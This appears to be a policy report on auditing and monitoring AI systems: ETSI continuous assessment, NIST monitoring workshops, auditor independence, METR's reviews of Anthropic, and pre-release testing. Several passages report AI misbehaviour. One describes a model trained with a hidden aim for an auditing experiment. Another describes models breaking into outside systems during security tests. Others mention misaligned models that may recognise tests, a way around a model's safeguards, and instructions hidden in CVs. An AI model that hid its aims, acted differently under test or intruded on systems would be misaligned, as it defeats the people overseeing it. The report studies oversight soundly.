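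The two methods find different problems. ISO explains that auditors generally work from samples because they have limited time and money. Software can read every log entry, so it may catch a leak that a human auditor's sample would miss. But an auditor who talks to ACME's support agents might learn that they paste customers' details into a private chat, which the software doesn't scan.

ISO wrote its guidelines for auditing an organisation's procedures rather than a product, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right skills. ETSI cites the 2018 edition, which ISO replaced in May 2026. The main changes concern remote auditing, so the comparison still holds.

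### What starts a new check

ETSI divides the triggers for a new cycle into proactive and reactive ones. Proactive triggers are planned, such as a weekly scan or the release of a new model. Reactive triggers are events that suggest something has gone wrong, such as a sudden loss of accuracy, a security problem or a large change in the data.

The ticket assistant has only planned triggers, since its scan runs every week and at each deployment. ACME could add a reactive trigger, such as a customer's privacy complaint. This would help ACME find leaks sooner, but only leaks that customers notice.

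### Self-assessment, outside assessment and certification

ETSI distinguishes three roles. The auditee, usually the provider, is responsible for the system. The auditing party judges the evidence, and a third party attests to the result, meaning it formally tells others whether the system conforms. One organisation can hold more than one role, depending on which of three paths the company takes.

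In self-assessment, ACME chooses the metrics, runs the software, reviews the report and records its own status. This is cheap, and engineers can act on the results the same day, but nobody outside ACME has to look at the limit or the evidence.

In third-party assessment, ACME gives the report and the evidence to an outside auditor, who reaches an independent conclusion and normally issues the attestation. The auditor must also, "where applicable", verify or formally accept ACME's scope and metrics. Verification would mean examining whether 0.5% is a reasonable limit, whereas an auditor could formally accept the limit with little examination. A regulator who relies on such audits should require verification.

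In certification, an accredited body audits the report produced by either of the other paths and issues or revokes a certificate. ACME could give that body's computers direct access to the evidence, so the certificate renews or lapses automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". ACME would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

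In this arrangement, the company under audit can alter its own evidence. To address this, Knoblauch and Großmann, who originated the method, proposed in *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (2023) that the auditor seal the measuring software and take a digital fingerprint of its code and settings. If ACME then changed the scanner to ignore phone numbers, the fingerprint would no longer match. ETSI's specification includes encrypted storage and integrity checks, but doesn't require the scanner to be sealed in this way.

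### Is a leak rate of 0.3% a secure pass?

ETSI's example report classifies the assistant as "conformant" based on its 0.3% leak rate, but omits the sample size. For example, the software might have found 3 leaks in 1,000 sampled outputs.

Three leaks is a small count, so another sample could easily contain one or six. The 95% upper bound on the true leak rate is about 0.8%, or 0.9% if ACME uses the upper end of a two-sided interval. An assistant that leaks personal data in 0.8% of its outputs would average 8 leaks per 1,000 outputs, but about 4% of samples of that size would contain three or fewer. ACME therefore can't rule out a leak rate well above its limit, even though the assistant passed.

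With 1,000 outputs, the upper bound falls below 0.5% only if the software finds no more than one leak. A larger sample would lower the bound even if the leak rate stayed the same. If ACME found 12 leaks in 4,000 outputs, the rate would still be 0.3%, but the one-sided upper bound would be about 0.49%, just inside the limit.

Random variation can also make a good system fail. Suppose the true leak rate is 0.3% and ACME samples 1,000 outputs every week. About 8% of the samples would contain more than five leaks and exceed the limit, so the assistant would fail roughly four times a year. Customers could see a living certificate lapse and return although the assistant had not changed. The certification scheme would need a rule for doubtful results, such as taking a larger sample before changing the status.

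The scanner makes mistakes too. If it recognises only half of the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%. False alarms make the measured rate too high, and staff could estimate how often they occur by reading the flagged outputs, which would take a few minutes for three outputs. Finding missed leaks is harder, because someone has to read a sample of the outputs that the scanner passed.

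ETSI's specification covers some of these problems. It requires companies to identify known sources of uncertainty, including any AI in the measuring tool, and recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variation. ETSI's own example does neither, even though the program that recognises names is probably an AI model.

The metric also combines answers and log entries, which could hide a serious fault. Suppose ACME scans 99,000 log entries and 1,000 answers. If 200 log entries and 100 answers contain personal data, the combined rate is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3%. The assistant passes even though one answer in ten contains personal data. Separate limits for logs and answers would prevent this.

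ACME's engineers set the limit, documenting that a leak rate below 0.5% was an acceptable risk. Neither of the laws that ETSI cites contains that figure, and ACME's written requirement allows no clear-text personal data. ETSI says a company must justify a limit by the system's purpose and setting. False alarms make some flagged entries unavoidable, but they don't show that customers should tolerate real leaks in one in every 200 answers.

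A regulator should also read the word "conformant" narrowly. The example report lists Article 15 of the AI Act among its references, but that article covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and ACME measured only detected leaks. The result supports the claim that the assistant passed its leak test in July, but doesn't show that it complies with Article 15.

### Detecting a change in the data

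ETSI's second example is the model that forecasts an online shop's sales for the coming week. The auditing software looks for drift every day and after each deployment.

It uses the Population Stability Index (PSI), a common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. An analyst sorts the data into groups, called bins, and calculates the share of the data in each bin before and after the change. The formula adds up one term for each bin:

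PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. A share's term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has risen or fallen, so increases and decreases can't cancel out.

ETSI doesn't give the data behind its example, but a small calculation shows how the index works. Suppose the shop sorts its orders by value.

| Order value | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
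|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.102 |
| €20 to €50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over €50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.139 |

The total is about 0.24. By the rule of thumb in ETSI's example, a value below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift, and anything higher, such as the 0.27 in ETSI's example report, is major drift. A value of 0.24 is therefore moderate drift, but it would fail because the company's limit is 0.20.

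In that report, the index had been above the limit for three consecutive days, and the company has to retrain the model and adjust how it scales the inputs. But the written limit doesn't mention three days, so it is unclear whether a single bad day would also have made the system non-conformant. A company should decide in advance how many days count, because otherwise it could wait for a better day whenever the result was bad.

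The choice of bins can decide the result. If the shop combined its two cheaper groups, the old shares would be 0.8 and 0.2 and the new ones 0.6 and 0.4. The PSI would then be about 0.196, just under the limit of 0.20, and the same orders would pass. ETSI's example doesn't specify any bins. An auditor who checks only the limit would miss the choice of bins, which matters just as much.

The index also doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate. A model might still forecast well when large orders become more common. Or customers might place the same mix of large and small orders but buy half as many umbrellas after a dry spring, so the PSI for order value would stay at zero while the umbrella forecast was badly wrong. The shop learns its actual sales a week later, so it could compare them with the forecasts directly. PSI is more useful when outcomes take longer to learn, as with loans,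 where a borrower may not default for a year.

The software compares live data with the model's training data, so the two will look alike again once the company retrains the model on recent orders. The index will fall almost to zero even if the new model makes worse predictions than the old one, and the next cycle would then record a successful repair. The company also needs to measure forecast accuracy to find out whether the repair worked.

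### What legal force the specification has

No law requires a company to use ETSI's specification. ETSI describes continuous assessment as a way to meet the AI Act's intent, "rather than being an explicitly mandated mechanism itself", but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

Under its disclaimer, the specification is not guaranteed to be technically accurate or to conform to any law. Companies could easily get a stronger impression from the publicity, in which ETSI (2026) announced a "new standard enabling continuous compliance" that was aligned with the Act.

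It is also not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman explains that a harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, which reviews the finished text and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI is one of three bodies that can write such standards, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the other two, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for planning those under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert recorded in October that their standard on quality management had been through this process.

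This difference affects who has to justify their position. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can cite it as evidence of compliance, and an authority that disagrees needs a reason to look further. A provider that relies on ETSI's method has to explain why its metrics and limits satisfy the law, so ACME would have to justify its choice of 0.5%.

### Has anyone used it?

The best evidence of practical use comes from an earlier version of the method, which was designed for cloud security. Knoblauch and Großmann describe a pilot with two services from banking industry partners that handled sensitive personal data banks exchange with regulators. A program called Clouditor collected evidence from both services and checked it against a selection of security requirements. A certification body received the results and issued a certificate.

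The pilot showed that the technical steps could work from end to end, but it tested cloud security rather than an AI model. Cloud security is easier to audit because questions such as whether a company has encrypted its storage have fairly clear answers, unlike the question of what error rate is acceptable for a hiring tool. Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that people still had to turn the requirements into measurements, and that automation reduced quality in some respects.

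The published evidence is thinner for AI. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a trial on a system that answers questions about medical images. The researchers trained the system on a research dataset and applied only part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. The trial can show that the method is feasible, but not that it catches faults that would otherwise harm patients.

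At least one company, Knogin, sells software for continuous auditing. Its page, *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit* (2026), advertises quick weekly scans, fuller monthly ones, and extra checks after a new model or a security incident, but lists no customers. The software also fingerprints each piece of evidence so that later changes can be detected. Fingerprinting wouldn't reveal flaws in how the evidence was collected, such as a scanner missing half the leaks.

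No provider seems to have published results from applying the 2026 specification to a product in ordinary use. Much of the supporting work also comes from the same few people. Großmann helped devise the method at Fraunhofer FOKUS and chairs the ETSI working group on AI that developed the specification. Such overlap is common in technical standards, where the experts on a new method are often its inventors, but it makes an independent trial more valuable.

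Meanwhile, its supporters are extending the method. In *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2026) apply it to general-purpose models, with thresholds for capabilities and risks. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* plans to use AI to write tests, run them and document the results. This could make audits much cheaper, but someone would first have to audit the AI that writes the tests, the difficulty Brown describes.

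Many companies have yet to reach that stage. Brown quotes a letter from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, which had examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds use AI. APRA found that few had continuous validation or monitoring that could detect problems such as drift or bias in time. Many of their internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills to assess AI. A small firm selling a hiring tool is unlikely to be better prepared than these large, closely supervised companies.

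## What limits auditing after release?

Other organizations have also struggled to monitor their AI, as the Australian banks and insurers did. In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, one for federal officials, one for a small group of outside experts and a larger one for its AI Consortium. More than 200 people took part. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. The table applies each kind to the supermarket's hiring tool.

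| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Does it still rank suitable applicants highly? |
| Operational | The service stays consistent | Does it lose applications at busy times? |
| Human factors | People understand the system and get good results from it | Do recruiters read the reasons for a ranking? |
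| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Can an applicant hide instructions to the tool in a CV? |
| Compliance | The system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Do applicants learn that the supermarket uses the tool? |
| Large-scale impacts | The system's wider effects on people | Do many employers reject the same people because they use the same tool? |

Five obstacles affect all six kinds. Practitioners lack methods they trust, and one participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Practitioners often can't see what data a model uses or how its parts fit together. Vendors add features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. Monitoring can also be expensive, particularly for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

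This evidence comes mostly from people who work on monitoring, so it shows which difficulties they face but not how common each one is. The papers date from June 2025 or earlier, so some of the remarks about agents may be out of date.

### What should a compliance monitor count?

Rao and colleagues found that, for compliance, deciding what to monitor was harder than working out how to monitor it. For functionality, their participants were mainly interested in how to measure it.

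To check compliance with the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, for example, the supermarket, like ACME, could count how often staff change the tool's output, but a low figure would be hard to interpret. If recruiters overrule 2% of rankings, the tool may be excellent, or the recruiters may be approving whatever it suggests. The supermarket might learn more from another measure, such as how long recruiters spend on each application.

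The finding is plausible but rests on little material, because compliance was among the least discussed of the six kinds. Rao and colleagues list only two difficulties specific to compliance. Few companies check whether customers break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to produce images of child abuse, and the rules keep changing and differ between countries. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when compliance fails so often.

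### Who should monitor, and how often?

Workshop participants did not agree on who should do the monitoring. For the hiring tool, it could be the developer of the underlying language model, the software company that built the tool, the supermarket or an outside evaluator. Participants also asked who has to repair a fault once somebody finds it. They noted that outside evaluations are often one-off and wanted arrangements that would let outsiders keep testing.

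They were equally unsure about timing, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Some wanted checks at fixed intervals, others after particular events, and nobody had settled when a company may stop re-evaluating an old model. With fixed intervals, if a fault begins at a random moment and the next audit always catches it, the fault lasts for half the interval on average, which is six months with a yearly audit and three and a half days with a weekly one. A regulator could therefore set the interval by weighing the damage a fault would do in that time against the cost of each audit.

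In practice, audits don't always catch the fault, and more frequent audits won't help if the evidence can't reveal it.

### Outputs that nobody can mark

Unlike benchmark questions, the 10,000 replies that a customer-service assistant might send in a week have no answer key. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dolin and colleagues, who found that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Staff can check a sample, but a small sample easily misses rare errors. If 1% of the replies contain a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding none.

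Auditing the hiring tool is difficult because the supermarket only sees how well the people it hires do the job. If it hires the top ten of 200 ranked applicants, it will know after a year how well those ten perform, but not whether any of the other 190 would have been better. The supermarket could hire a few lower-ranked applicants at random and compare them with the rest, but few employers would want to hire people for the sake of an audit.

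### Logs that auditors may not read

Logs could supply some of the missing evidence, but they often contain private information, such as what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that a company may not be legally able to share such logs without consent, and that its contracts with business customers may also forbid it. Even with names removed, the time and details of a conversation can sometimes identify the person.

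Some developers therefore summarise conversations automatically and study only the totals. This protects users' privacy but hides rare events. Suppose a summary tool reports only topics that appear in at least 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about one medicine in 40 conversations, the auditor would not see it. A lower cut-off would reveal more such cases but make it easier to identify the people involved.

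### Evidence split between companies

Even when the law allows access, the evidence may be split among several companies. Suppose an update to the language model makes the hiring tool less favourable to older applicants. The model's developer knows when it changed the model and what data it used, but not who applied. The supermarket knows who applied and who got an interview, so it can see that fewer older people are being interviewed, but not why. The software company between them may have only part of each company's information.

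Auditors may also be unable to get evidence when employees use AI services on their personal accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no company that sees how people use it. One participant described these models as harder to monitor and impossible to retract.

### Harms outside the measurements

Audits usually look for harms that somebody expected. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to find. They also complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on what reaches the news.

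Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to report. Suppose a change to the hiring tool reduces one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Among 20,000 applicants from that group, about 200 would lose an interview, but no individual applicant could tell that the change was the reason. To detect the harm, someone would have to calculate the group's interview rate, and the company may never have recorded who belongs to the group.

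An audit can also be accurate but leave out part of the system. Anthropic runs classifiers (filters) that block its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. During that time, an audit could have found that the classifiers worked extremely well on the traffic they received. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to list every route to the models and check whether the classifiers ran on each one.

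### When the company can shape its own results

In the examples so far, the company has wanted the audit to succeed. But a company may instead want a good result, and it often chooses the measurements, as ACME did when it set its own limit for leaks. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026), Burnat and Davidson of the University of Bath simulated what can happen when a company with that freedom faces repeated audits.

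The simulated company makes twelve reports, one every six months, on a single figure, such as the percentage of complaints that an online platform handles correctly. The true figure drifts slightly at random. In each report, the company states a figure and the number of people included in it, and the auditor decides whether to check the report. If the auditor checks, it learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the stated and true figures is too large to be chance.

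The researchers tried five kinds of misreporting. The company could report old figures, exaggerate by a constant amount, or pick the most flattering of several defensible definitions. It could also report on fewer people when results were poor, or exaggerate only in reports that it knew nobody would check. Against these they set five audit policies:

- one audit, of the sixth report;
- an audit of every third report;
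- audits of four reports chosen at random, with the dates announced in advance;
- an audit of every third report that also flags any report covering fewer than 500 people;
- two planned audits, followed by an audit of every later report once the auditor sees a gap above four percentage points.

The table shows when the auditor first flagged a company that exaggerated by five percentage points, on average over 30 runs.

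| Audit policy | Exaggerates every time | Also covers fewer people | Exaggerates only between known audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Report 6 | Never | Never |
| Every third report | Report 3 | Never | Never |
| Four random audits, dates announced | Report 2.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample | Report 3 | Report 3 | Never |
| More audits after a suspicious result | Report 5 | Never | Never |

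Small samples can hide exaggeration in a platform's reports. When the true figure is near 50%, chance could explain a gap of about 3.1 points in a report on 1,000 people, but about 9.8 points in a report on 100. An auditor could therefore detect a five-point exaggeration in the first report but not in the second. Burnat and Davidson prove that auditing every report would not solve this problem as long as the auditor accepts small samples. Requiring a minimum sample size does solve it, but would also flag an honest platform that has few users in some group.

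Adding audits after a suspicious result left only four of the twelve reports unchecked under constant exaggeration, compared with eight when the auditor checked every third report. But it left ten unchecked when the company knew the audit dates, because the two planned audits found nothing suspicious and so led to no others.

Keeping the dates secret made the largest difference. When the auditor drew four dates at random and did not announce them, it always caught a company that exaggerated every time, at report 2.3 on average over 30 runs. It also always caught a company that guessed the dates, at report 3.1 on average over 30 runs.

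Audit dates can be kept secret from a company only if someone outside it chooses them. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool writes its own testing schedule, so it knows the test dates in advance. A market surveillance authority could surprise the provider by requesting the logs from a week it chooses afterwards. Access to old logs would help even if the audit dates were public, because an auditor could then check the periods between audits, which the simulation doesn't allow.

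Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. In the simulation, an honest company had roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm at each audit, or about a 19% chance of at least one over four audits if the results are independent. A stricter test kept the overall rate at or below 6.5%. But when every third report was audited, the stricter test delayed catching a company that picked flattering definitions by an average of 1.5 reports.

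The study contains no data from real companies, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers so that the strategies would work. The simulated company gains nothing from cheating and faces no penalty when the auditor catches it, so the results can't show whether real companies would find cheating worthwhile. The simulation also makes auditing too easy in one respect, because auditors always learn the true figure when they look, which the auditor of a hiring tool or a chatbot usually can't do.

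### Paying the auditor

An outside auditor should make such misreporting harder, but the company under audit usually pays the auditor. If it dislikes a finding, it can hire someone else next year or keep the report to itself, as some employers in New York did with their bias audits.

An experiment with pollution inspections suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign some auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came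 from changing who paid the auditors. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that an AI model is safe.

The largest AI developers have the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, so no single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee.

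Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies a stricter test to the nonprofit METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on these grounds, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

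Social ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they don't show that METR has softened a finding. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily and could end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor after a bad report.

### Access that is too shallow

An independent auditor also needs enough access to test the company's claims. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. That team could presumably have written a competent report saying it had found no hidden aim.

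An auditor's request for access can be useful even before the auditor has read anything. After some of its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

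Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which the company's own model, Claude, then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Some automation was unavoidable because no team of people could read that many transcripts. But a model from the same developer may share the blind spots of the models it checks. An outside reviewer could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the transcripts that neither stage flagged.

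### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much an outside reviewer can learn from a company's documents alone. One section of the *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, assesses the risk that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that any severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

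In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the written evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether that evidence was complete. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had also received answers to more than two dozen questions.

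Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were reliable. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples, left out of the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

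The most useful information for a regulator is the reason for the rating. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, the rating may not hold for the next, more capable model. Effective safeguards would give more reason to expect it to last.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers say its feedback led to minor clarifications, wording changes and an improvement in methodology, but did not change any of their conclusions. Readers can therefore have some confidence in this review. Letting companies veto audits is still a poor general rule, because the public might never learn about a review that a company had blocked.

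The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

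On 5 November, METR published two results of deeper access, both about whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The October review covered a different subject, so the comparison is imperfect, but this result suggests that deeper access lets a reviewer question specific claims as well as the overall argument.

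The public gained less from the extra access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

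Reviews like these can have an effect without legal force. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic had agreed to the review and had a reputation to protect. A company that sells hiring software to supermarkets might ignore such a finding.

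### Standards for the auditors

Better rules for auditors could address some of these weaknesses. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about the technology, to an older general standard for certification bodies. The older standard treats payment by the client as a potential threat to the auditor's impartiality and requires certification bodies to manage that threat, but it doesn't forbid the payment.

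ISO/IEC 42006 would help a regulator identify qualified certification bodies. But these bodies examine how a company manages its AI rather than how its products behave. A certification body would check that ACME had a sound procedure for choosing its limit on leaks, and could certify the company without deciding whether 0.5% was the right limit. The standard also does not cover work like METR's, which produces a judgement about risk rather than a certificate.

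In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2024) go further and propose a permanent board that would write auditing standards and keep revising them. They argue that fixed standards could do harm, because AI changes so quickly that auditors would soon be checking the wrong things. Rao and colleagues quote their warning that today's standards are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". A partial precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to set standards for the firms that audit listed companies and to inspect their work.

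Defenders of private auditing reply that governments lack the people and the speed to do this work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving results set by the government, which could withdraw the licence of any that were too lenient. New York's experience gives this view some support, since the city department that reviewed 32 companies' bias audits found far fewer problems than the State Comptroller's staff did. But the Comptroller is also a public official, so the case supports having a second checker more than having a private one.

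Anthropic defends private evaluators on different grounds. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can study that information and publish their reasoning. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because those supervisors have legal powers.

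Most of these positions are compatible. Private firms could do the audits while a public board inspected them, as in accounting. The main disagreement is over who can choose and dismiss an auditor. A common fund would take some of that power away from the company, and so would Hadfield and Clark's licences.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science. Financial auditors check standardised statements by established methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has a settled way to test such claims. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence about this risk public so that researchers can work out what the standards should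 be.

If Cotra is right, a standards board created now couldn't say what score would show that a frontier model is safe. It could still decide how much access auditors need, which financial ties disqualify them, and what a company may remove from the published report, because those rules don't depend on knowing how to measure misalignment.

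## Should regulators put more weight on tests before release or on checks in use?

A regulator with limited staff has to decide whether to concentrate on tests before release or checks in use. This became a public argument in Washington in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested releasing AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. President Trump's order in June kept the government's review voluntary, but the argument continued.

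### The case for testing first

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model and a ban on releasing any that fail. Sexton points out that the US already vets medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and worries about catastrophic, possibly irreversible harm, such as a biological attack.

The argument for testing before release is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, a developer that publishes the weights gives up control over what people do with them and can't take them back. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards with further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly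 capable open-weight AI systems* warns that harmful abilities can spread irreversibly this way. If an audit found a month after publication that such a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, the developer could delete its own files, but everyone else's copies would still work.

A regulator has more options when the developer runs the model on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton uses the case to show that decisions made without a legal procedure can be arbitrary, but the case also shows that a government can stop a hosted model after release.

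Regulators also have more leverage before a launch, because delay is expensive for the developer. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Ball is objecting to delays, but the same pressure would probably make a company waiting for permission hand over documents quickly. After release, customers depend on the product, and the regulator usually has to justify withdrawing it.

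This leverage is weaker for a country whose market developers can do without. Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's business secretary, rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026, partly because the country might lose access to foreign models if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

### The case for checking systems in use

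Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, rejects the comparison with drugs because a drug has fixed chemical properties, while a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that a government certificate could reduce some risks but would give at most "a false sense of security". Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, whereas developers often build a new model in months. Castro also expects political interference and thinks determined criminals would download foreign models instead.

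Neither Lyons nor Castro asks regulators to monitor systems in use instead. Lyons relies on companies' reputations and lawsuits over actual harm, and Castro wants more money for CAISI's voluntary testing. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for continuous supervision because a single checkpoint suits products that stay the same. For example, a credit model trained before the pandemic could work as designed afterwards and still misjudge borrowers.

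Some harms also depend on how people respond to a system. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that the most consequential harms often come from users adapting, systems interacting, and affected people changing their behaviour. If job applicants learned which phrases a hiring tool scores highly and copied them into their CVs, the tool might no longer tell good candidates from bad ones, and a test on last year's applications would not show this.

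These arguments are stronger against a general certificate of safety than against a test for a known danger. Lyons's own example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic discovered this through testing, withheld the model from the public, and gave a small group of companies access to strengthen their defences. Testing before release worked here, and Lyons's objection is to the government requiring it. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for required tests when a catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay.

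One weakness of checks in use is that many organisations don't carry them out. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Sexton acknowledges that tests before release are also hard to carry out, because CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to review models systematically. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, without which safe models could wait months for a review.

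The dispute over open weights is mostly about how bad the result must be to block a release, and who has to prove it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights, but would block a release only if other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would likewise allow open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Under either approach, somebody would still have to test a model before publication to find out whether it was an exception.

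### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses

Suppose a customer-service assistant charges a customer twice in one of every 100,000 conversations. Its developer tests it on 10,000 prompts that resemble real conversations. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

The test would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If people then used the assistant a million times a day, it would double-charge about ten customers daily.

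Monitoring works well for a fault like this. About 70 customers would be charged twice in the first week. If one in five of them complains, the company will receive about two complaints a day and can refund everyone it finds in its payment records. Delaying a useful product for months to prevent these double charges would probably not be justified.

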